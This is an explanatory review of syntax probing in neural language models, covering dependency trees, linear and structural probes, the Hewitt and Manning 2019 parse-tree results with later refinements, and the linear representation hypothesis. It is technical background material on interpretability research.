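# Syntax Probing as a Precursor of Modern Interpretability Methods

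## Background: parse trees, word vectors and probes

Syntax probing tests whether a neural network trained on text represents the grammatical structure of sentences internally. A researcher runs sentences through the network, saves the vector (a list of numbers) that it computes for each word, and trains a much smaller model, the probe, to predict grammatical facts from these vectors. The method developed in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, from about 2016. In its best-known result, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning at Stanford showed in 2019 that a single linear map could recover much of a sentence's parse tree from a language model's vectors. Researchers now apply similarly simple probes to much larger models and to other properties, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue in *Mechanistic?*,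 a history of the field, that this newer work is open to the same objections as the earlier work, in particular that it lacks "causal grounding".

### Sentences as trees

Stanford NLP's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, in which Hewitt presented the 2019 result, uses the running example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". Readers understand that the chef had no food. But the sentence also contains the string "the store was out of food", and a program that paired each verb with the nearest noun before it would pair "was" with "store".

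A dependency tree records the right pairing. Every word except the root, usually the main verb, attaches to exactly one other word, called its head. In one standard scheme, "was" is the root here, "chef" attaches to "was" as its subject, and "ran" attaches to "chef" because it describes which chef is meant. "To" attaches to "ran", and "store" attaches to "to". The eleven words have ten links, or edges, between them, and the tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path connecting them. "Store" is right next to "was" in the string but four edges away in the tree, while "chef" is six places from "was" in the string but only one edge away in the tree.

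English grammar makes some of these edges visible. A present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, so one writes "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" even though the singular noun "cabinet" is nearer to the verb. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) introduced an influential test based on this agreement and called a noun like "cabinet" an agreement attractor. To choose reliably between "is" and "are", a system needs some equivalent of the edge from "keys" to "are". Sentences with attractors are the ones worth testing, because a system can usually choose correctly without that edge. A network that received only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, was wrong in only 4.2% of cases, because so many subjects are right beside their verbs.

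Language models are trained to predict words in large amounts of ordinary text, without being given such trees. Hewitt still expects them to learn syntax because it would help them predict. If the chef is out of food, a likely next sentence is "After stocking up on ingredients, the chef returned to the restaurant." If the store were out of food instead, the next sentence might say that the chef found no food and tried another store. This argument doesn't show whether any given model has learned syntax.

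### Words as vectors

Neural networks work on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Older programs such as word2vec assigned one fixed vector to each word, so "store" had the same vector in every sentence. ELMo and BERT, the two language models that Hewitt and Manning studied, compute a vector for each word in its context, so the vector for "store" changes when the rest of the sentence does. They start with a fixed vector for each word, and each layer then computes a new vector for every word from the vectors one layer down, mixing in information from the other words. With twenty-four layers, the eleven-word sentence about the chef yields 264 vectors of around a thousand numbers each. Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be pieces of words. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or in many papers a "hidden state" or "representation".

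A parse tree is discrete, while an activation is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, so relating the two requires some kind of mapping. The simplest candidate is a linear map, in which each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, with the same weights for every word. A linear map can rotate, stretch or flatten the space, but it cannot apply a rule such as "if this number is high, ignore that one". Hewitt illustrates the idea with a map that flattens three dimensions into two. The distances between "chef", "store" and "was" reflect the tree only after the map is applied.

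When the output is a single number, the weights define a direction in activation space, and the output measures how far an activation lies along it. Several such directions together span a subspace, such as a plane. Linzen and colleagues found a clear example of a direction in an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a kind of recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. They trained it to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural, then looked for the axis along which its fifty-dimensional word vectors varied most. That axis separated singular from plural nouns almost perfectly, although the network had no access to spelling, including the final "s". Because the network was trained to predict grammatical number, this direction is less surprising than it would be in a model trained only to predict words.

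### How a probe works

Belinkov (2021) formalizes the method in *Probing Classifiers*. Let *f* be the model under study and *f*ₗ(*x*) its activations at layer *l* for an input *x*. The probe *g* is a second model that maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a property *z*, such as the part of speech of each word. The researcher freezes *f*, runs sentences with known labels for *z* through it, and stores the activations, then trains *g* on some of the sentences and scores it on the rest. The score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as much as on the model and its training data, even when a paper reports it as a fact about the model.

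Freezing matters because if the model kept training, its activations would adapt to the labels and the score would describe the adapted model. The slide that introduces the method in Hewitt's March 2020 Stanford lecture, *Analysis and Interpretability of Neural NLP*, includes a warning against fine-tuning. The probe is tested on held-out sentences because it can score well on its training sentences by memory alone.

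The simplest choice for *g* is a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio define as softmax(*Wh* + *b*) in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The probe multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix of weights *W* and adds constants *b*, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities, one per label. Alain and Bengio worked on image classifiers and compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they list.

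That fall occurs because deeper layers arrange information about the image so that a weighted sum can separate the classes more accurately. The deeper layers don't hold more of this information, since each layer computes its output from the layer before and can lose information but never add any. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a property is, and a low score may mean only that the property is present in a form that a linear map cannot extract.

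Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, applied the recipe to subject-verb agreement. They ran 1,000 sentences, each with five words between subject and verb, through a two-layer LSTM already trained to predict words, and labelled every activation "singular" or "plural" according to the main verb. They then fitted ten probes, one for each of five kinds of internal vector in each layer. On new sentences, the probe on the upper layer's hidden state was right 90% of the time when the language model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, and 62% of the time when it did the reverse. In the lower layer the figures were 74% and 57%. Guessing gives 50%. The gap between the two cases is wide, though each test set had only between 50 and 100 sentences.

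They also trained separate probes for each position in the sentence. A probe trained at the subject did poorly a few words later, while probes trained at those later positions did well at all of them. The LSTM apparently encoded grammatical number differently at the subject than at later words, so a probe trained at one position can fail to detect information that is present at another.

A probe's score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Belinkov imagines a result of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Even a clear margin over a baseline needs careful interpretation, as Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) show in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. They trained classifiers to recover a sentence's length, its words and their order from a single vector for the whole sentence, using 150,000 Wikipedia sentences for training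 and 25,000 for testing. On length, always naming the most common class would score 20.1%, while probes on a plain average of the word vectors scored between 45% and 65%, even though averaging keeps no count of words. They favour the explanation that the numbers in word vectors scatter around zero, so the average of many lies closer to zero than the average of few. On this account, longer sentences end up with shorter vectors, and a probe can use that difference to estimate length.

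The method has hardly changed since. *LPASS* (2025) describes the usual set-up for today's large language models as a linear classifier after each layer, which may predict something as simple as the number of lines in a piece of code.

### The field before 2019

Belinkov dates the first studies of this type, on fixed word vectors, to 2015. In 2016 Adi and colleagues studied whole sentences, and Linzen and colleagues began testing agreement in recurrent networks. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, introduced the name "diagnostic classifiers" for probes. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, assembled ten probing tasks and ran them on three sentence encoders trained in eight different ways. By October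 2018 there was enough of this work for a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, which drew 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups. Its organisers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, count four names for the technique. They also relay a warning from two participants, Zhang and Bowman, who found that a classifier could identify parts of speech quite accurately from the states of a network with random, untrained weights, which suggests that the classifier itself may have been learning the task.

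### Testing behaviour and training probes

In the Stanford NLP post, Hewitt sorts this literature into observational and constructive studies. An observational study evaluates a model on the task it was trained on, often with handmade inputs. A constructive study specifies a family of functions by which the model may encode some property, then fits the function in that family that best recovers the property, called the probe.

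Agreement tests are the standard observational case. The researcher writes two versions of a sentence that differ only in the verb, such as "The chef who made the pizzas is" and "The chef who made the pizzas are", and checks which one the language model gives the higher probability. In an early study, Linzen and colleagues found that an LSTM trained directly to predict the verb's number erred in 0.83% of cases. An LSTM trained as a language model erred in 6.78%, and a far larger language model from Google erred in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. They concluded that training a model to predict words is not enough for it to learn agreement.

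In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) reversed much of that conclusion with better-tuned LSTMs and a stricter test. They replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form, so that meaning could not help with the choice of verb. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Their English models still picked the right form in 74.1% of the nonsense sentences, compared with 81.0% of the originals. In Italian the figures were 85.5% and 92.1%, close to native speakers' accuracy. The English figures are rough because they rest on only 41 original sentences with nine nonsense variants each, but the results in the study's other three languages support the same conclusion.

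A test of this kind shows that a network gets agreement right, but not where the relevant information is stored or in what form. Constructive studies investigate those questions. Hupkes and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to work out nested sums given in words, then examined how the best ones did it. After the network has processed "three" in "five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)", a procedure that solves one bracket at a time would have −1 stored, while one that keeps a running total would have 6. Hupkes and colleagues fitted linear probes for both quantities, because a probe should read a value out, not compute it. Predictions of the running total correlated with the true values at 0.95, and predictions for the bracket-by-bracket procedure at 0.52.

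Hupkes and colleagues infer from a result like this that the network computes the quantity in question. Hewitt makes a weaker claim in the Stanford NLP post. He argues that a constructive study cannot settle whether a model has learned a phenomenon, and that it instead answers a substitute question: "does my model encode X phenomenon in a manner extractable by my probe?" The finding depends on both the model and the probe, so a different probe might have given a different result.

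A successful probe shows that a property is decodable, meaning that some probe can predict it from the activations. Further questions need other kinds of experiment. Control experiments, such as giving the same probe arbitrary labels to learn, test whether the probe learned the property from its training labels instead of reading it from the activations. Behavioural comparisons test whether the probe's reading tracks what the model does, as in the split that Giulianelli and colleagues made between right and wrong verb choices. To find out whether the model uses the property, a researcher has to intervene by changing its encoding in the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. The reading may also fail to hold on new data, and held-out sentences from the same collection are a weak test of that. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a probe for harmful requests on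 Gemma-3-27b-it, an open-weight model from Google, that scored 100% on held-out data similar to its training data but 16.5% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests from another source.

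## Decoding experiments on syntax: recovering parse trees with a linear map

The probes described so far mostly predict one label or number, such as whether a verb is singular. A parse tree is harder to predict because it relates every word in a sentence to every other word. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) treats the problem as one of matching distances. Any two words are some number of edges apart in the tree, and their activations are also some distance apart in space. If these distances matched for every pair, the activations would contain the whole tree, since the pairs of words at distance one are exactly the tree's edges. The raw distances have no reason to match, because activations hold a great deal besides syntax, so Hewitt and Manning looked for a linear map that would make them match.

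### The structural probe

Let *h*ᵢ be the activation of word *i* at one layer, a list of *m* numbers (768 in BERT-base, 1,024 in BERT-large). The structural probe is a single matrix *B* with *k* rows and *m* columns, which turns *h*ᵢ into a list of *k* numbers, *Bh*ᵢ. The predicted distance between words *i* and *j* is the squared length of the gap between their new positions:

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

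The probe computes the squared distance between two words by subtracting one word's activation from the other's, multiplying the result by *B*, and summing the squares of the *k* resulting numbers. The same *B* applies to every pair of words in every sentence, so it cannot adapt to a particular tree.

The formula has an equivalent form, with ᵀ for the transpose of a matrix or vector:

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² = (*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)ᵀ*A*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ), where *A* = *B*ᵀ*B*

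In this version, the matrix *A* defines another way of measuring distance between the original activations, without moving them to a new space. It stretches some directions and gives others no weight. Suppose activations had only four numbers, and the fourth recorded how common a word is. A matrix *B* that copied the first three numbers and dropped the fourth would give an *A* with three ones and a zero on its diagonal, and zeros everywhere else. Under that *A*, the distance between two words that differed only in how common they are would be zero.

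Hewitt and Manning trained *B* on the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that linguists parsed by hand. Training adjusts *B* by gradient descent to make this sum as small as possible:

Σₛ (1/|*s*|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | *d*(*i*, *j*) − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² |

Here *s* runs over the training sentences, |*s*| is the number of words in a sentence, and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between words *i* and *j* in the correct tree. A forty-word sentence has sixteen times as many pairs as a ten-word one, so dividing by |*s*|² keeps long sentences from dominating. The bars around the gap denote absolute value. The formula in Stanford NLP's blog post omits them, and without them training could lower the sum without limit by making every predicted distance larger.

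To recover a tree for a new sentence, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree of the predicted distances, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They need this step because the predictions are not whole numbers, so the true edges can't be found by picking out the pairs at distance one. The tree can be built by starting from any word and repeatedly adding the shortest link between a connected word and an unconnected one. It depends only on the order of the distances, so taking the square root of every prediction would give the same tree. Hewitt and Manning score the result by the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), the share of true edges that the recovered tree contains, leaving out punctuation. They also report a distance correlation, which compares the ranking of all predicted distances in a sentence with the ranking of the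 true ones.

Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe to predict each word's depth, the number of edges between it and the root, because distances don't show which of two linked words is the head. This probe has its own matrix *B*, trained so that the squared length ‖*Bh*ᵢ‖² approximates the depth of word *i*. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the root, and the deeper word on any edge is the dependent.

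### Why squared distances suit trees

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because squaring worked better in their experiments, and they left the reason to future work. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Reif, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric explanation. Its construction assigns each edge of a tree its own unit vector, at right angles to all the others. It places the root at the origin and every other word at the sum of the edge vectors on the path from the root to that word.

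Take "the chef was hungry". Universal Dependencies (UD), the annotation scheme behind most of the later studies below, makes "hungry" the root. "Chef" and "was" attach to "hungry", and "the" attaches to "chef". With three edges there are three unit vectors, and the words have these positions:

- hungry: (0, 0, 0)
- chef: (1, 0, 0)
- was: (0, 1, 0)
- the: (1, 0, 1)

The six pairs then work out as follows.

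| Pair | Difference | Squared distance | Edges in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| chef, hungry | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| was, hungry | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| the, chef | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| the, hungry | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| chef, was | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| the, was | (1, −1, 1) | 3 | 3 |

The squared lengths of the four position vectors are 0, 1, 1 and 2, equal to the words' depths, so the same placement would also work for the depth probe.

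This works for any tree. Subtracting one word's position from another's cancels the vectors for the edges that both paths from the root share, leaving one unit vector, with a plus or minus sign, for each edge on the path between the two words. Because these vectors are perpendicular, the squared length of their sum equals the number of edges on that path, by Pythagoras' theorem. PAIR, a Google research group that published a companion essay on the construction, calls it a Pythagorean embedding.

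Unsquared distances cannot exactly represent a tree in which a head H has three dependents X, Y and Z. Each dependent should be at distance 1 from H and at distance 2 from the other two. The path from X to Y through H then has length 2, the same as the straight line, so H must be the midpoint between X and Y. By the same reasoning, H is the midpoint between X and Z. Y and Z must therefore be the same point, although they should be 2 apart, and this is true in any number of dimensions. Any verb with a subject, an object and an adverb creates this structure, so unsquared distances could not represent most ordinary sentences exactly. With squared distances, the dependents only need to be √2 apart, which they are if they lie at right angles as seen from H, and each extra dimension makes room for one more dependent.

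PAIR extends the negative result to every power between 1 (plain distance) and 2 (squared distance), showing that a head with enough dependents cannot have them all at the required distances. At a power of 1.5, for instance, the dependents would have to lie about 105 degrees apart as seen from the head, and at most four directions can all be that far apart.

One drawback of squaring, which Hewitt and Manning note, is that squared distances can violate the triangle inequality. True tree distances always obey it: the distance from X to Z is never more than the distance from X to Y plus that from Y to Z. For example, three points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4. A probe can therefore output a set of distances that no tree has, though the spanning tree step still returns a tree.

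The construction shows that a vector space can represent any parse tree exactly, given one dimension for each edge. PAIR adds that this property is robust when the space has many more dimensions than the tree has nodes. Even randomly chosen directions are nearly at right angles in such a space, so a network wouldn't need to assign an exact axis to each edge. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network arranges its activations in anything like this way.

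### The 2019 results and their baselines

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo, which is built from LSTMs, and two sizes of BERT, which is a Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. They compared these models with four baselines that carry information useful to a parser but could not have learned to parse. The figures are for the Penn Treebank test set, with *B* at full size.

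| Source of the distances | UUAS | Root found |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Averages of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| Those vectors passed through an untrained LSTM | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 of 12 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5% | 89.4% |
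| BERT-large, layer 16 of 24 | 81.7% | 90.1% |

The chain uses no vectors and gets almost half the edges right, since many English words attach to a neighbour. ELMo's context-free vectors do much worse than the chain because they don't encode word position. If "the" occurs twice in a sentence, both occurrences have the same vector, so every linear map puts them at distance zero and the spanning tree links them to each other. The weighted averages score slightly above the chain because they encode some information about position, with the weight of each other word halving with each step away from the word being represented.

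The untrained LSTM is the most informative comparison. It is as wide as an ELMo layer and receives the same word vectors, but its weights are random. Hewitt and Manning found that most of its trees were the chain with simple deviations. ELMo's layer 1 scores seventeen points higher, and that gap comes from training on text. They did not run an untrained BERT, so BERT's gap of nearly twenty-three points over the untrained LSTM combines the effect of training with that of a different architecture. They did, however, develop their hypothesis on LSTMs and apply it to BERT without modification, which counts in the method's favour.

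Hewitt and Manning conclude that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly" in the models' geometry. This is a fair approximation, but at 82.5% of edges recovered, the probe would typically miss about three of the nineteen edges in a twenty-word sentence, and most long sentences would contain at least one mistake. Some of the errors come from the set-up. Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors of words that BERT splits into several tokens, so they treat BERT's score as a lower bound. They also expected a multi-layer neural network to parse more accurately from the same activations. They preferred the linear probe because it tests the stricter claim that distances between all pairs of words fit the tree, not just the links between neighbours in the tree.

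Hewitt and Manning next varied *k*, the number of dimensions that *B* keeps. In all three models, accuracy rose with *k* up to 64 or 128 and then levelled off. About a tenth of the available dimensions was therefore enough, and they had no explanation for why models of different width and design should need about the same number. A smaller *B* also makes the probe less flexible. With 64 rows, the probe for BERT-large has about 66,000 adjustable weights, compared with about a million at full size, so it is less likely that the probe's own capacity produced the trees.

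In Stanford NLP's post, Hewitt relates the distances to subject-verb agreement. He fed BERT-large four versions of a sentence with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb, and the probe still put the subject and verb close together. The result was similar when he changed the verb to the ungrammatical plural form, so BERT was probably not just pairing the verb with a noun that matched it in number. The recovered trees had other faults, such as "the" attached to a verb. Hewitt offers the four sentences only as an illustration.

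### Changing the training objective

The structural probe learns to predict every pairwise distance, but its main score counts only edges. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) trained the same matrix *B* to recover edges directly. They kept the distance formula and replaced the loss with that of a structured perceptron, an older method for training parsers. Each training step computes the minimum spanning tree under the current distances, then subtracts its total length from that of the correct tree. The difference is zero if the two trees are the same. Otherwise it is normally positive, and training reduces it by shortening the correct edges and lengthening the wrong ones.

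Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the structural probe with the perceptron on the last layer of multilingual BERT, using treebanks in nine languages. The perceptron had the higher UUAS in seven of them, with an 11.1-point lead in English, while the structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. These results fit the two objectives. The spanning tree algorithm can find the right edges if the map places linked words near each other and other words further away, even if the distances between words at opposite ends of a sentence are badly wrong. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues turned the predictions into trees and measured distances within those trees, the average difference in correlation fell to 0.0006.

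Probes with the same number of weights can make the same activations seem to contain quite different amounts of syntax. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS, because parsing researchers understand it well. One reviewer objected that the perceptron loss builds the requirement of a tree into training, so nobody could tell whether the probe had found trees on its own. The researchers replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into tables of distances. That reply seems right, and it limits what either probe can show, because both are trained to find a structure that the researcher chose in advance.

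White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, questioned the restriction to linear maps. There is no obvious reason for a network to store syntax in linear form. A neural probe could test this, but it would have far more weights, which would make the comparison unfair. White and colleagues used a kernel instead, a formula that replaces the distance with a non-linear one and adds no weights. Their most successful version, the radial-basis function (RBF) kernel, computes the squared distance as

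2 − 2 exp(−‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. The value is 0 for identical vectors and levels off towards 2 as they move apart. Again with multilingual BERT, UUAS rose in all six languages they tested, from 57.96% to 62.77% in English and from 48.52% to 56.96% in Tamil. (The English figures are far below those of 2019 because the model, layer and treebank all differ.) Two other kernels brought no consistent gain. White and colleagues infer that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information non-linearly. They also point out that the RBF formula resembles the one BERT uses for attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word's new vector draws on every other word. The two agree up to a constant factor if the mapped vectors all have length one.

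The scores don't support the inference about non-linear encoding. For any given *B*, the RBF distance rises whenever the linear distance rises, so both put the word pairs in the same order, and a spanning tree depends only on that order. The English matrix trained with the RBF kernel would therefore recover the same trees in the ordinary linear probe, with the same score of 62.77%. A linear map that good exists, but training with the 2019 objective didn't find it. White and colleagues explain that the kernel might help training because it reduces the influence of words that are far apart, so training concentrates on the close pairs that UUAS counts. The penalties they added on large weights may also have contributed. Their result is better evidence for Hall Maudslay and colleagues' finding that the training objective strongly affects the score.

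### Heads, labels and annotation schemes

All the scores so far depend on how the correct tree is defined. In a sentence with "has chased", UD makes "chased" the root and attaches "has" to it. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) makes "has" the root instead, and generally places function words such as prepositions higher in the tree. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained structural probes on both schemes in thirteen languages. They combined the distance and depth probes to produce a complete tree with a head for every word. Their procedure allows one word to be the head of another only if its predicted depth is shallower, then chooses the tree with the smallest total predicted distance between linked words.

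In Kulmizev and colleagues' experiment, UD trees recovered from layer 7 of multilingual BERT were on average three points more accurate than SUD trees. The advantage exceeded ten points in Italian and Japanese, but SUD trees were more accurate in some layers for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish. Fully trained parsers did about equally well on UD and SUD (89.9% and 89.6%), so SUD is not simply harder to learn. BERT may link content words directly, as UD does, or distance probes may fit some tree shapes better than others. UD trees are flatter, with an average height of 4.2 edges compared with 5.9 for SUD, and the size of the preference in a language correlated with how much the two schemes' trees differed in shape. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

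Even a tree with correct heads lacks something that matters for meaning. In "the cat chases the mouse", both nouns are dependents of "chases", one edge away and at the same depth. Swapping them leaves every distance and depth unchanged. To recover the difference, a probe needs the label on each edge, such as "subject" or "object". Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the label is in the direction of the edge. Their polar probe is still a single linear map. It takes the difference between the vectors of two linked words and trains the map towards two goals at once. The first is the structural probe's loss. The other compares pairs of edges, and it rewards the map for making edges with the same label parallel and edges with different labels perpendicular:

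(cos(*Bs*, *Bs*′) − *t*)²

Here *s* and *s*′ are the difference vectors of two edges, and *t* is 1 if their labels match and 0 if not. Averaging the mapped edges with the same label gives that label's reference direction. A new edge gets the label whose reference direction is most nearly parallel to its mapped vector. Subtracting the word vectors in the opposite order reverses the edge's vector, so whether it points with or against the reference direction shows which word is the head.

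Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on the English Web Treebank, which contains blogs, emails, reviews and similar text. In distinguishing same-label edges from different-label ones, where guessing scores 50%, the polar probe reached 95%, the structural probe 74% and the raw activations 80%. The raw activations probably score well because words of the same part of speech lie close together, and knowing that a word is a determiner or an adjective already reveals much about its edge. On a randomly initialised model the polar probe scored 50%, so its accuracy depended on what the model had learned in training. Across the layers of Llama-2-7b, an open-weight model from Meta, the share of edges recovered completely (both words, which one is the head, and the label) was about 90% higher with the polar probe than with the structural probe. The polar probe did not improve plain UUAS.

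The polar scheme uses one direction for all edges with the same label, whereas the construction of Reif and colleagues gives every edge in a sentence its own direction. Sharing directions means that trees no longer fit exactly. In "big red book", both adjectives attach to "book" with the same label, so ideal polar edges of equal length would put them at the same point, although they are two edges apart in the tree. A trained map has to compromise between matching tree distances and keeping one direction per label. The results indicate that this compromise does little harm on ordinary English. The best size for the polar map was again 128 dimensions.

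### Syntax across the layers

Probes on BERT do best in the middle layers, but a single UUAS per layer doesn't show which parts of the tree become readable first. *Derivational Probing* (2025) separates the main structure, which is the edges between the root verb and its direct dependents, from local structures, which are the edges inside phrases such as the subject. For every layer, the study trains a structural probe on a weighted mixture of that layer and all the layers below it, then scores the two groups of edges separately. The expected layer for each group is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by how much each layer improved the score. If UUAS on some group rose only at layer 2, by 20 points, and at layer 5, by 10 points, the expected layer would be (20 × 2 + 10 × 5) / 30 = 3.

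In BERT-base and BERT-large, local structures had lower expected layers than the main structure for all four sentence types in the study, so the probe could recover phrases such as "the brilliant architect" at earlier layers than the whole clause. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that reads from left to right, both kinds of structure became readable at about the same depth. All the sentences have a single clause, and an automatic parser supplied the reference trees, so the pattern may not extend to complicated sentences.

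*Derivational Probing* also relates these timings to agreement mistakes, using sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". BERT-base preferred the ungrammatical verb in 16 of 1,000 cases, and in those cases the main structure tended to appear earlier than usual. BERT-large made 17 mistakes, and in those the structure tended to appear later than usual. The paper suggests that there is an optimal range of layers for putting a clause together, but this is little more than a hypothesis, because the mistakes were so few and the two models showed opposite patterns. Word meaning may also affect the probe's readings, which researchers test for with "Jabberwocky" sentences made of invented words.

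### Newer and larger models

Diego-Simón and colleagues give the most direct comparison of BERT with later models. Their strict score, which requires the right edge, head and label, was 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2-7b and 60.6% for Mistral-7B. All three peaked at layer 16. BERT, the oldest and smallest of the three, did best, although the abstract describes the code as increasingly precise in the latest models. BERT has a structural advantage on this test because it learns to fill in hidden words and uses the text on both sides of each word. Llama and Mistral predict the next word, so their vector for "chef" in "the chef was hungry" cannot reflect "was hungry". A lower score for such a model need not mean that it handles grammar worse. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, cite a comparison of 32 models by Agarwal and colleagues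 in which probe accuracy did not predict success on grammatical tests.

Chen and Chin themselves used the structural probe to look for something its training trees leave out. They trained 64-dimensional probes on every layer of thirteen open-weight models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Then, without further training, they applied the probes to a thousand sets of questions like these:

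- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

Chen and Chin analyse the pronoun as one edge away from the verb "eat" or "ate" in every version, so a probe that captured only tree distance would predict the same distance each time. Instead, in all thirteen models and at most layers, the predicted distance between "he" and "ate" was shorter than that between "him" and "eat" in the first question, and the distance between "him" and "eat" in the second question was longer. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one, since the pronoun and verb are adjacent in both "him eat" and "he ate".

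Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phase theory, part of the linguist Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, in which the grammar builds a sentence in chunks called phases and closes each one when it is complete. A full clause such as "he ate" is a phase that contains both the subject and the verb. The other two versions have no such clause around the pair, and in the infinitive a smaller phase boundary falls between the two words. If models represent words in the same completed phase as closer together, the distances should match those observed. To rule out an effect of the main verbs' meanings, Chen and Chin compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?", and the infinitive again had the longer distance in all thirteen models.

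They also replaced the activation of the main verb in one question, in an early layer, with that of a verb from another type of question, and measured the probe distances in later layers. Replacing the activation of "expect" with that of "think", for example, should pull the subject and the lower verb together and push "what" and the subject apart, because "think" signals a full clause. The opposite swap should do the reverse. All four changes went in the predicted direction in eight of the thirteen models. The words of the question stayed the same, so surface features such as length or the presence of "to" cannot have caused the shifts. But the experiment didn't measure changes in what the model writes, so it doesn't show that the model uses phases to choose words.

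The effects are also small, and their source is uncertain. The shifts in subject-verb distance were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, while the average predicted distances were around two to three for pairs that are only one or two edges apart. The probe's general error on these questions is therefore larger than the shifts. Chen and Chin ran an automatic parser over the questions and confirmed that the tree distances stay constant, but the probe learned from the treebank's own annotation. They acknowledge in a footnote that on a different analysis "him" in "expect him to eat" attaches to "expect", which puts it two edges from "eat". If the treebank's annotators used that analysis for infinitives but not for full clauses, the probe would have learned to predict a longer distance in infinitives, and phases would not be needed to explain that part of the pattern.

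## Theory: the linear representation hypothesis and its relation to the parse-tree result

A linear map can recover most of a parse tree from a language model's activations, even though the model was not trained on parse trees. The linear representation hypothesis, a more general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, would explain why such simple probes work. If it is true, we can read a feature by taking a weighted sum of activations and change it by adding a vector to them. Many current methods for monitoring and steering language models depend on one or both of these operations. But the hypothesis has several versions, and the parse-tree result fits some of them much better than others.

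### From word analogies to a named hypothesis

The idea behind the linear representation hypothesis predates the name. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that arithmetic on the word vectors learned by a recurrent language model could capture relations between words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen", as if one fixed offset stood for the change from male to female. Word2vec, which Mikolov's group released the same year, made these analogies famous. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts that results were uneven. GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy questions in its original evaluation but less than 30% on a larger benchmark from 2016.

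*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from word vectors to neural networks in general and popularised the name "linear representation hypothesis". Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers that use the term and found two new ones in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They also sorted a sample of these papers by how they use the hypothesis. The largest group doesn't test it, but cites it as a reason for using linear probes, steering vectors or similar tools.

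### Features as directions

Elhage and colleagues split the hypothesis into two properties. Decomposability means that a researcher can describe an activation in terms of separate features, each with a meaning that doesn't depend on the values of the others. Linearity means that every feature has its own direction *W*ᵢ, and that an activation is a weighted sum of these directions:

*h* = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

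Here *x*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is present. The network may need many non-linear layers to work out that a word is the subject of its clause, but the hypothesis requires only that it store the result linearly.

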